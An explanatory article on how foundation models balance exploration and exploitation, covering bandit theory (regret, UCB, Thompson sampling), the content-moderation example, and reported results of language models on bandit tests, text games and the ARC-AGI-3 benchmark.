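# Uncertainty and exploration when foundation models make decisions in new situations

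## The problem of acting while still learning

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained once on broad data and then used for many different tasks. Language models such as GPT-4 are the most familiar kind. People increasingly ask these models to make decisions as well as answer questions, often without anyone knowing in advance which decision is best. The model has to act first and learn from the results, so what it learns depends on how it acts.

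Suppose a content moderation model must publish or block each post on a platform. Most posts resemble something in the training data, but then a new slang term spreads, and it is unclear whether people mean it as abuse or as a joke among friends. If the platform publishes a post containing the term, a human reviewer can check the post and record whether it was harmful. If the platform blocks the post, usually nobody reviews it, and the model gets no evidence about the term.

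*Adaptive Foundation Models for Online Decisions* (Li, Xu and Luo, 2024) assigns points to each outcome of this choice. Publishing a harmless post earns 1 point, publishing a hateful one loses 0.5, and blocking earns 0.5 either way. If a fraction *h* of some kind of post is hateful, publishing that kind earns 1 − 1.5*h* on average, which is better than blocking only when *h* is below one third. Suppose the model estimates that 40% of the slang posts are hateful, but the truth is 10%. It expects publishing to earn only 0.4, so it blocks. Blocking provides no evidence about whether a post was hateful, so the estimate stays at 40% and the model keeps blocking. The platform earns 0.35 points less per post, on average, than it would by publishing, for as long as the slang lasts, and its records never show the mistake.

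(The opposite mistake repairs itself. If the estimate is 10% and the truth is 40%, the model publishes, the reviewers object, and the estimate goes up.)

According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), Meta's models automatically remove unambiguously harmful posts, and a learning algorithm helps decide which of the remaining posts go to human reviewers. Reviewers' time is scarce, but the system learns a post's true severity only if it sends the post to a reviewer.

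### Foundation models and bandits

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Bommasani and colleagues, introduced the term "foundation model" because they considered "language model" too narrow. They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished on its own and serves as a common base for many task-specific models. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists three distinguishing features: broad data, training by predicting missing pieces of raw data, and adaptability.

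Adaptability matters most when a model must act while still learning, and developers can provide it in two main ways. They can fine-tune the model, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that training sets. Or they can leave the weights alone and explain the task in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples, as *Foundation models in brief* (2022) describes. Adapting to information in the prompt is called *in-context learning*. When a model makes a series of decisions, the examples in its prompt are usually the record of its own earlier choices and their results, so that record contains no examples of actions it hasn't tried.

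Statisticians were studying this kind of problem, which they call the *bandit problem*, long before foundation models existed. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines that look alike but pay differently, and can find out what a machine pays only by playing it. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the basic version. An algorithm has a fixed set of actions, called arms, and a number of rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's fixed but unknown distribution. It does not observe the rewards the other arms would have given.

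Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition. Slivkins contrasts a news website that picks a headline for each visitor with an investor who picks one stock each morning. The website never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on a different headline. The investor can look up every stock in the evening, including those not bought, so always buying the current favourite loses no information. The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows formally that a learner who saw every arm's reward in every round could do well by following the best average so far.

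Since it does not see them, it has to divide its rounds between *exploitation*, which means choosing the action that looks best on present evidence, and *exploration*, which means choosing an action partly to learn from its result. The model in the slang example was following a *greedy policy*, which only exploits.

Moderation is a *contextual bandit*, meaning that each round begins with some information that affects the rewards. Here, that information is the text of the post. No single arm is best any more, since "publish" is right for some posts and very wrong for others, so the learner needs a rule that maps posts to actions. But the learner can use evidence from one reviewed post containing the slang term to judge the next one. A pretrained model helps a good deal because its internal representation of text already places similar posts near each other.

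The contextual bandit assumes that blocking a post today has no effect on what people write tomorrow. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) instead treats moderation as a closed loop over the whole platform, with several kinds of intervention and competing objectives. In its simulations, policies designed for this closed loop had the lowest overall losses. The bandit is still a reasonable place to start for the narrower question of how to learn about an unfamiliar kind of post.

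The usual score for a bandit algorithm is *regret*, the reward it lost by not always taking the best action:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_{a} f(a,x_t)-f(a_t,x_t)\Big)$$

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *xₜ* is the context in round *t*, *aₜ* is the action taken, and *f* is the average reward of an action in a context. A plain bandit problem has no *x*. Because the formula uses average rewards, choosing the best action adds no regret even if it happens to turn out badly. The formula also counts every round, including the early ones the learner spent exploring. If the learner eventually settles on the best action, its regret curve flattens. The blocked slang posts add 0.35 each, indefinitely, so their regret curve is a straight line.

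### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model might put the chance that a post is harmful at 50% either because reviewers have judged thousands of posts like it and split evenly, or because nobody has ever judged one.

*Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the outcome that more data cannot remove. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. Exploration is useful only when the uncertainty is epistemic. If reviewers are evenly divided on a type of post, a thousand more labels will not change that, but ten labels on an unseen type could change the decision for every later post of that type. The system's estimate is 50% in both cases, so it cannot tell from that number alone where a trial would be useful.

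### Two arms, worked by hand

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and arm B does so with probability 0.6, and both otherwise give nothing. The learner doesn't know these probabilities and tries each arm once.

With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, A succeeds and B fails. The average so far is then 1 for A and 0 for B, so a greedy policy keeps playing A. A's average will fall towards 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because it already includes one success. B's average stays at 0 because the policy never plays B again. Because of one unlucky pull, the learner loses 0.1 a round, which adds up to about 100 over 1,000 rounds and keeps growing in longer runs.

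Averaging over many runs makes this problem look milder than it is. With probability 0.3, B gives a reward in the first pulls and A does not, so the greedy policy keeps choosing the better arm and loses almost nothing. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes the typical pattern as linear regret with a large variance. In its example, the greedy policy has no regret after the first pulls with probability 0.81 and fails to find the best arm with probability at least 0.01. Someone who ran that example only a few times would probably conclude that the greedy policy works well.

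The crudest fix is to play a random arm a small fraction of the time. This keeps the learner from getting stuck, but if the fraction stays constant, the learner never stops wasting trials, and a random trial is as likely to pick a clearly bad arm as a promising one. Two better rules have become standard.

The first is the *upper confidence bound*, or UCB. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, score each arm by its average reward plus a bonus:

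$$\text{score}_j=\bar{x}_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

Here *n* is the total number of plays so far and *n* with subscript *j* is the number of plays of arm *j*. After one play of each arm, both bonuses are 1.18. A scores 2.18 and B scores 1.18, so UCB plays A, as the greedy policy would. But each play of A shrinks A's bonus, while B's bonus grows as *n* increases. If A gives no reward on either of its next two plays, UCB returns to B on the fifth play. Even if A gives a reward every time, UCB returns to B on the seventh.

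Auer and colleagues prove that the expected regret of this rule grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of plays. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that, in the long run, logarithmic growth is the best possible. But the proven bound is too loose to be useful for a short test with closely matched arms. With a gap of 0.1 between two arms, the bound at 1,000 rounds is about 553, while playing the worse arm every time would give a regret of only 100. The bound does not drop below the regret of always playing the worse arm until roughly 7,100 rounds. For shorter tests like this, the rule's regret has to be measured by running the test.

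The other standard rule, *Thompson sampling*, dates from 1933. It requires a *posterior*, the probabilities that the learner assigns to the possible truths after seeing the data. Suppose the learner starts out treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After one success with A, its distribution for A is Beta(2,1), which puts more weight on high rates. After one failure with B, its distribution for B is Beta(1,2), which puts more weight on low ones. Thompson sampling draws one possible success rate for each arm from these distributions and plays the arm with the higher draw.

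How often will that be B? The density of A's distribution at a rate *x* is 2*x*, and the chance that B's draw exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*)², so the probability is

$$\int_0^1 2x(1-x)^2\,dx=\frac{1}{6}$$

If the learner tries B and it pays, the chance of playing B in the next round rises to 3/10. If B misses again, it falls to 1/10. It never reaches zero. (A greedy policy with the same prior would rate A at 2/3 and B at 1/3, and could come back to B after four straight misses from A. That is a little better than never.)

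*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which Thompson sampling wastes noticeably fewer trials than random exploration. The learner has tried two actions a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action five times, with 2 successes. The second and third actions look about equally good on average, but the third is far less certain. Thompson sampling picks the first action 82% of the time, the third 18% of the time, and the second almost never. Random exploration would split its trials evenly among all three. In the tutorial's simulations, with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the greedy policy sometimes stayed on a worse action permanently, while Thompson sampling had settled on the best one by the thousandth round in the vast majority of runs.

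They also warn against a common misreading of Thompson sampling that confuses epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. The method draws a plausible success *rate* for each action, not a plausible *outcome*. Suppose someone instead simulated one payout from each of the two well-tested actions and chose the winner. The poor action would win outright whenever it paid and the better one missed, which is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16% of the time. This would continue however much data came in, because the outcome of a single play stays random after the rates are known.

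Deliberate exploration is not always necessary, though the two-arm example can't show this because it has neither many arms nor varied contexts. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) shows that a greedy policy can do well when there are very many arms. The policy moves on when an arm disappoints, and among so many there is likely to be a good one that never does. The paper calls this free exploration. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* also cites near-optimal results for greedy policies in some contextual problems, where variety in the contexts can lead the policy to explore without trying to. In content moderation, a post that uses the new slang term in an obviously friendly message might get published anyway, and its label would then help with other posts that use the term. Whether this happens often enough on a given platform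 has to be measured.

### What counts as a new situation

The phrase "new situation" covers at least three different things, and a model that copes with one may fail at another.

In the moderation case, only the inputs are new. The model still chooses between publishing and blocking, and the payoffs for each have not changed, so much of its earlier knowledge still applies. It needs some sign that this post is unlike the ones it has data on, and then labels for a few posts of the new kind.

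In the two-arm case, the learner knows its options but has no information about their rewards. Pretraining may be of limited use here. A model that has read a great deal about medicine can make a sensible first guess between two drugs, but it can find out which of two unlabelled buttons gives a reward more often only by pressing them.

The hardest case is when the rules and the goal are also unknown, as in a video game without instructions. The player has to work out what the buttons do, which objects matter, and what counts as winning. Actions now change the situation, so an informative experiment may be ten steps away, and a careless step can make it unreachable. Bandit problems lack this structure, so the relevant theory is reinforcement learning, which deals with sequences of actions that have lasting effects. Regret also becomes hard to measure, because the tester may not know the best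 possible play. It is often more practical to compare how many actions the model and human players need.

### Why exploration has to be cheap

In the two-arm example, updating the posterior meant adding 1 to a number. Only a few simple models can be updated so easily. A large neural network has billions of weights, and nobody can compute the exact posterior over them. Russo and colleagues describe several ways to approximate a posterior, but the computation takes noticeable time even in small problems. For a route-recommendation exercise, one of their methods produced a good approximate sample in well under a minute. That was still too slow for the thousands of simulations they wanted, so they turned to faster approximations. A busy platform could not spend even several seconds per post on this kind of computation.

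The computation needed for each decision must also not grow much as data accumulate. If a method rereads all its past records before each decision, the millionth decision takes a thousand times as much computation as the thousandth, and the first million decisions together require about 500 billion readings of old records. If the computation per decision grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, the millionth decision takes twice as much as the thousandth. Exploration is *scalable* here if it stays practical both for a very large model and after a very large number of decisions. In-context learning has a similar problem, since the record in the prompt gets longer with every round.

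Li and colleagues asked at a 2024 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference, how a foundation model in a new situation can explore well enough to resolve its uncertainty without using too many resources. They cited an experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues in which GPT-4 failed at a simple bandit problem unless it received a summary of past choices and rewards prepared outside the model. They proposed GPT-HyperAgent, which adds a small uncertainty-tracking component to a pretrained model.

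Results have changed since then. By late 2026, some models were learning unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people need, but in other tests some models of the same generation still stopped investigating too early. A claim that foundation models can or cannot explore therefore means little without the model, task and date.

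## Testing exploration with simple choice problems

The usual way to test whether a language model explores is to have it play a bandit problem whose answer the tester already knows. The tester writes a small program that gives each of a few arms a reward probability. The model receives a prompt with a description of the choice and the results so far, then names an arm. The program draws a reward for that arm and adds it to the record in the next prompt, so any learning has to happen in-context.

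### Setting up the test

The tester first picks the number of arms, the gap between the best arm and the rest, and the number of rounds, or *horizon*. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) used five arms in their main test. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. Most runs lasted 100 rounds. They also ran an easier version with four arms and a gap of 0.5.

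A large gap between the arms' success rates can make a test of exploration too easy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues mention a parallel study by Wu and colleagues in which GPT-4 quickly settled on the better of two arms with a gap of 0.6. If the success rates were 0.8 and 0.2, pulling each arm once would give a success on the better arm and a failure on the worse one 64% of the time, so a greedy policy would also do well. But a very small gap is no use in a short test. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5 and only 50 rounds, even a player who tried each arm 25 times would see the worse arm ahead about one time in five.

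Because rewards are random, the tester has to repeat the run many times. Suppose a model gets stuck on a bad arm in 10% of runs. A tester who does ten runs has a 35% chance of seeing no stuck run, and with forty runs that chance falls below 2%. Forty runs of 100 rounds take 4,000 calls to the model for one version of the prompt. Krishnamurthy and colleagues made about 200,000 calls to GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was slower and much more expensive, so they mostly did only ten runs per prompt with it.

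As a shortcut, they also showed the model a ready-made record of 30 rounds and looked only at its next choice. This didn't work well, because the result depended on which policy had produced the record. Even UCB chose a least-tried arm 46% of the time after records of random choices and 9% after records of its own choices. Two GPT-3.5 prompts that failed in full runs also looked normal in this test.

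Finally, the tester runs a greedy policy, UCB and Thompson sampling on the same problem. They take very little compute, so running each one 1,000 times is easy. The results depend on the exact version used, though. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a UCB bonus of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the arm has been played. That is smaller than the bonus in the original rule, so their UCB explores less.

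### What average reward can hide

Suppose two players face the five-arm problem. The greedy player settles on the best arm in 52% of runs and on a worse arm in the other 48%, roughly the rate Krishnamurthy and colleagues found for their greedy baseline. If we simplify by assuming that it settles almost at once, it earns 0.52 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 0.4, or about 0.504 per round on average. The careful player tries every arm 20 times, earning an average of 0.44 per round, and we assume that it then always identifies the best arm and stays with it.

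After 100 rounds, the greedy player has about 50 points on average and the careful player has 44. The careful player catches up around round 167, and by round 1,000 it leads by 584 to 504. A tester who stopped at round 100 would therefore have preferred the greedy player, even though it scores lower over 1,000 rounds.

Luck makes the comparison even harder. Over 100 rounds, chance alone shifts a run's average reward by about 0.05 in either direction, a quarter of the difference between always playing the best arm and never playing it.

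The simulated baselines show the same problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues rescale reward so that never playing the best arm gives an expected score of 0 and always playing it gives 1. After 200 rounds the median greedy run scored 0.60 and the median Thompson sampling run scored 0.59. Yet in 47% of the greedy runs, the policy did not choose the best arm even once in the second half. With Thompson sampling this almost never happened. (The median is a particularly forgiving measure here. As long as fewer than half the runs go wrong, the median run is probably one that went right.)

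They call this kind of failure a *suffix failure*, because it concerns the last part of the run. For *N* runs of *T* rounds each, the rate is

$$\mathrm{SuffFail}(t)=\frac{\text{number of runs in which the best arm is never chosen from round } t \text{ to } T}{N}$$

Testers usually set *t* to the halfway point. As with the blocked slang posts, more rounds are unlikely to correct the mistake.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by spreading its choices evenly until the end of the run and never using what it has learned. To detect this, the tester calculates the least-chosen arm's share of the rounds in each run and averages it over all runs. Multiplying this average by the number of arms gives a figure between 0 and 1, where 1 means a perfectly even split. For a good algorithm, the figure falls as the run goes on.

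Regret is still worth reporting, since lucky payouts don't affect it. Dividing it by the regret of always choosing the worst arm gives *normalised regret*, which ranges from 0 to 1 and can be compared across tests with different rewards. But mean regret can hide a mixture of very good and very bad runs, so the tester should also plot how often each run chose the best arm.

### The 2024 results

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a compressed version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They varied the prompt in five ways:

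- The arms were either buttons to press or advertisements to show.
- The instructions were either neutral or hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation.
- The history was either a raw list of rounds or a summary with each arm's number of plays and average reward.
- The model gave either one arm or a probability for each arm.
- It either answered immediately or reasoned in writing first, which is known as *chain of thought*.

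That makes 32 prompt designs. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. They tried every design on GPT-3.5 but only a representative selection on GPT-4.

GPT-4 did better than the other two models but still mostly failed. With the plainest prompt (buttons, neutral instructions, raw history, immediate answer), it had suffix failures in five of ten runs. Its median reward was 0.63, compared with 0.55 for UCB, a standard algorithm, so a tester who looked only at reward would have concluded that GPT-4 explored better. In a longer test of 500 rounds, more than 60% of runs had suffix failures, and the reward fell far behind the baselines.

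Asking GPT-4 for probabilities removed the suffix failures, but the model kept choosing all the arms at similar rates. After 100 rounds, the least-tried arm's rescaled share was 0.41 and 0.49 with two of these prompts, compared with 0.28 for Thompson sampling.

Only one combination explored well. It used GPT-4 with the buttons, the hint, the summarised history, temperature 0, and a reminder at the end of each prompt to reason first. Without that reminder, three of ten runs had suffix failures. They then ran the successful prompt for 200 rounds, forty times, next to an otherwise identical prompt with the raw history:

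| Player, 200 rounds | Median reward (rescaled) | Suffix failures | Least-tried arm (rescaled share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.60 | 47% | 0.03 |
| UCB | 0.70 | 2% | 0.12 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.59 | 0% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4, raw history | 0.65 | 12% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4, summarised history | 0.54 | 3% | 0.29 |

The prompt with the raw history earned more reward in the median run but got stuck about four times as often, so choosing by median reward would again have favored the wrong prompt.

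The summary gives each arm's play count and average reward. It adds no information to the full list of results, and when rewards are just yes or no, it keeps everything that UCB or Thompson sampling would use. The summary saves GPT-4 from counting and averaging up to 200 results itself, but on its own it did not produce exploration. With a summary, neutral instructions and no written reasoning, GPT-4 followed a greedy policy, choosing the arm with the best average so far in 99% of rounds, and had suffix failures in six of ten runs.

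Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite related results from Park and colleagues, who got both GPT-4 and GPT-4o to succeed on the same five-arm problem. Their prompts also processed the history first, weighting each result according to how likely the model had been to choose that arm. Without the weighting, both models failed.

This helps only with problems where someone can write the summary. A problem with five arms needs five averages, but in the moderation example from the previous section, almost every post is different, so there is no obvious set of averages to put in the prompt. Krishnamurthy and colleagues make the same point about contextual bandits in general, and suggest that a separate statistical model might have to produce the summary.

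### When the arms have meaningful names

UCB treats its arms as numbered slots, whereas a language model reads their names and learned a lot about words during pretraining. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) measured how much the names matter. Each run had ten rounds, a summarised history, and three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. They ran each condition ten times, shuffling the order of the arms each time. The model faced a plain bandit problem in one version, chose a field as a farmer in another, and recommended clothes in a third.

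Some runs labelled the arms with random strings. Others used ranks such as "Highest Reward", words of praise or criticism, or names that require everyday knowledge to interpret, such as a tank top and a heavy parka for a customer in a warm place. Each kind of meaningful label had a helpful version, which gave the best arm the attractive name, and a misleading version, which swapped the names of the best and worst arms.

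The main results had no noise, so each arm always gave its average reward and one trial of each was enough to find the best. UCB1, the standard UCB rule, tries each arm once, losing 25 points on the middle arm and 50 on the worst out of a possible 500, for a normalised regret of 0.15. A player who picks an arm at random and never tries another would average 0.5. A player can score well below 0.15 only with luck or a hint from the labels.

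These are the normalised regrets on the clothing task:

| Model and labels | Random | Helpful | Misleading | Misleading, negative rewards | Misleading, with warning | Misleading, with warning and "explore" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ranks | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, ranks | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, ranks | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
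| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, everyday knowledge | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

With random labels, Qwen3-32B did almost exactly as well as UCB1. With helpful rank labels it immediately chose the best arm, and with misleading ones it immediately chose the worst and usually stayed with it. On average it tried only 1.3 of the three arms in ten rounds. It's reasonable to start with an arm called "Highest Reward", but trying the right alternative once would have revealed the mistake.

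Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite moved only from 0.15 to 0.22 when the rank labels became misleading, but the clothing names in the last row moved it from 0.07 to 0.56. The small change with rank labels therefore doesn't show that the model is robust to labels in general. OLMo did poorly even with random labels, where its 0.47 is close to what a player would get by picking an arm at random and never switching.

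The comparison between models is not entirely fair, because Austin and colleagues limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning (roughly a hundred words) and set no limit for Gemini. They also ran each condition only ten times. Still, the effect on Qwen is far too large to be due to chance, and it persisted when they added noise to the rewards, with regrets of 0.89 and 0.80 at the two noise levels.

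The results in the negative rewards column are perhaps the strangest. Subtracting 100 from every reward changed the arms' rewards to −25, −50 and −75. This didn't change the best arm or the gaps between arms, so any sequence of choices had the same regret as before. Yet Qwen's regret with misleading ranks fell from 0.90 to 0.15, because it now tried the other arms.

In a follow-up, Austin and colleagues forced the model's first choice to be the arm with the attractive name and varied its reward from −2 to 2. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch after a negative reward. Gemini showed this pattern only on the clothing task with the everyday-knowledge labels. The size of the reward had no consistent effect. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models' responses reflect a scale learned from their training text, on which a negative number means something has gone wrong.

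The study also tested changes to the prompt. With misleading labels, a warning that the labels might mislead lowered Qwen's regret only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.78. Adding an instruction to explore lowered it to 0.19. But the same instruction raised Qwen's regret with helpful labels from 0.01 to about 0.17, because the model spent rounds on arms that the labels had correctly ruled out. For Gemini with the clothing names, the warning alone worked better than the warning plus the instruction, so no single wording was best for both models. Telling a model to explore also means that the experiment no longer tests whether it would explore without being told to.

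### Newer models

Results for the strongest recent models are scarce. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) included GPT-5, a 2025 model, in a two-arm test. In each round, the model sent an arithmetic question to one of two other agents, one of which answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds, GPT-5, GPT-4 and the small Qwen2.5-7B all tended to pick one agent early, sometimes the worse one, and use it almost every time. GPT-5 spread its choices somewhat more than the others.

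As the earlier calculation showed, 50 rounds are too few to separate 60% from 50% reliably, so ending up with the worse agent doesn't by itself show bad exploration. The models' near-total commitment to one agent is better evidence, especially because they did the same when both agents were equally good. But the experiment covered only three models, the newest already a generation old when the paper appeared, which is too little to support Choi and colleagues' claim that insufficient exploration is a fundamental limitation of current language-model agents.

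As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published standard bandit scores for the GPT-6 or Claude 5 generations. The closest substitute is a noisy choice test in *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), which includes GPT-6.1 Sol at its lowest reasoning setting. The model takes the role of a laboratory looking for a good protein variant among 160,000 candidates. It can make 60 measurements, each off by about 7%, and at every step it can measure a new candidate or re-test an old one. At the end it nominates one candidate, and only that candidate's true value counts, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem every round's reward counts.

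On an artificial set of candidates, a simple scripted rule spent 24% of its measurements on re-tests and ended with a candidate worth 7.87, where the best possible was 8.76. GPT-6.1 Sol spent 44% on re-tests and reached 7.67. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 75% and reached 7.62, while Gemini 3.1 Pro spent only 14% and reached 7.69. All five models in the study finished below the scripted rule. (The rule had some help. Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests afterwards, to give the best result on each set of candidates.)

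They split each loss into two parts, a method other testers could copy. The first part is the gap between the best candidate available and the best one the model measured. The second is the gap between the best one it measured and its final pick. Opus 4.7 lost mostly because it never measured the good candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched about as well as the scripted rule but often picked a candidate because of one lucky reading.

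On data from a real protein called GB1, Sol scored 6.36 to the simple rule's 6.09, though this lead is uncertain and Sol trailed the rule on another set of candidates. These results don't establish how a late-2026 model would do on the five-arm problem, especially with a higher reasoning setting.

### Checks before trusting a score

A good score can come from a flawed test. In *TextBandit*, Lim, Damerla and colleagues (2025) reported that the small model Qwen3-4B chose the better of two slot machines 89.2% of the time, compared with 51.1% for Thompson sampling. But machine 2 was the better one in every run, and they describe no shuffling, so a model that always answered "2" would have scored 100%. With five machines, Qwen3-4B chose the best one only 6.5% of the time, while random guessing would give 20%.

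The baselines also look wrong. Random choice between two machines should pick the better one half the time, but the reported figure is 31.8%. That is close to 32.1%, the expected average for random choice over tests with two, three, four and five machines, so the baselines may be averages over those tests. If so, Qwen3-4B did worse than both Thompson sampling and UCB, since its own average over all the tests was 44.6%.

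**Shuffle the order.** In every run, the tester should randomise both which arm is best and where it appears in the list. It also helps to include some runs in which all arms are equally good. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, did this with two arms that each paid 25% of the time. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 almost always began with the option listed first. At temperature 0, they then gave one arm at least 80% of their choices in 90% to 97% of runs. Their total reward was normal, and regret is zero by definition when the arms are equal, so only the record of choices shows the habit. (The models had to answer in a single token, with no room to reason.)

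A test should include random labels for the options, because scores with these labels show how well the model learns from rewards alone. If the test has only sensible names, a good score may just mean that the model guessed well from them. After testing with random labels, the tester can add helpful and misleading names to see how far each moves the score.

**Reward scale.** The tester should at least compare positive rewards with negative ones that have the same gaps. Dividing all rewards by 100 can also affect results. In the test by Austin and colleagues, it cut Qwen's regret with misleading ranks from 0.90 to 0.35, although with a little noise the figure was 0.77. The standard bonus in the UCB baseline assumes rewards between 0 and 1. With rewards of 25 to 75, a bonus of about 2 has little effect, so the tester should rescale the rewards before passing them to UCB.

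**Tests should compare raw and summarised histories.** With random labels on the farming task, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.15 with a summary and 0.38 with the full list. If a model passes only with the summary, the software that wrote the summary did part of the task, and the score will not apply to settings without that software.

In all of these checks, the tester should score the model's choices and ignore its stated strategy. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), exploration came up in 92% of the reasoning models' traces, but the strength of the stated intention to explore did not correlate with two of three measures of how new their choices were.

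Three kinds of labels, three reward scales and two history formats make 18 conditions. Running each condition forty times for 100 rounds takes 72,000 calls. A tester with a smaller budget could start from random labels, one positive reward scale and a raw history, and change one thing at a time. That takes six conditions and 24,000 calls, but it would miss combined effects such as the one in Qwen's results, where negative rewards almost cancelled the harm from misleading names.

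## Testing exploration in games, robot tasks and research

Bandit tests leave out the hardest kind of new situation, where the model also has to find out what its actions do and what counts as success. Researchers have built tests that come closer to this, using text games, video games without instructions, simulated kitchens and AI research projects. A model can do nearly perfectly on one test and fail most of the time on another.

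### Hidden rules in text games

*Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) starts with a task similar to the bandit problem. In this task, called Feature World, the model sees objects of different colours and shapes. One colour or one shape earns a reward, but the model isn't told which. It picks an object, learns whether that object earns the reward, and picks again. Picking a red ball after a red cube would test red twice, so a careful player picks objects whose colour and shape are both untried. With three colours and three shapes, a red cube, a blue ball and a green pyramid cover all six features, so three picks are always enough to find a reward.

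Each model got as many picks as the best possible strategy would need in the worst case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, found a reward about as often as that strategy. When only one combination of colour and shape earned a reward, most models did much worse, though Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to the optimum. GPT-4o did no better than random picking once there were more than seven colours.

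Their second game, Alchemy, also tests whether a player can use what it learned in one trial to do better in the next. The player dips stones in coloured potions to make them more valuable, then drops them in a cauldron to score. Hidden rules determine what each potion does. They stay the same for ten trials, so it makes sense to experiment early and use the results later. Sawyer and colleagues measured improvement by subtracting the first-trial score from the average score over the last five trials.

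With no extra help, none of the four models tested improved significantly. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have learned most of what it needed within the first trial. When the prompt told the models to summarise their observations after each trial, Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o improved, but o4-mini did not. The summaries contained only information already in the record, so the models had the evidence but did not use it well in raw form. GPT-4 had the same problem in the bandit test, but it was given a table of averages, whereas these models wrote their own summaries.

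In another test, the rules changed halfway through without warning. Gemini and Claude recovered if they had summaries and some background information about the game, but their scores collapsed if they had neither. GPT-4o had learned the first set of rules well but never learned the second. Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences between models mean little.

### ARC-AGI-3

Even in Alchemy, the model has the information that it is playing with stones and potions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) provides less information in its 135 small video games, which come without instructions. At each turn, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and takes one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last move. In the prompt, the model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win.

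The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make each game unlike existing ones. This limits how much a model can rely on its training data. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has learned.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its yearly competition. The private games are harder, and most work differently from the public ones. Keeping them private matters because a developer who knows a game can build the answer into the software around the model. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public games just by replaying human moves.

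Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, though a typical person might not solve them all.

### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed on their first attempt. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model finishes in *a* actions, the level score is

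$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

The foundation's printed formula also squares the 1.15, which would allow scores up to 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed that level. Reasoning and calculations inside the model don't count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves.

If people need 10 actions to complete a level, a model that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. In practice, the last model would score zero, because official runs stop a model after five times the human number of actions.

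The game score is a weighted average of the level scores. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A model that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people scores only 25%. Testers should therefore also look at how many levels a model completed.

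The score counts exploratory and purposeful moves together, which makes sense because a player often does both at once. But a low score can then come from poor exploration, poor planning or a wrong guess about the goal, and somebody has to read the replays to tell these apart.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. By 1 May there had been no real progress, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%.

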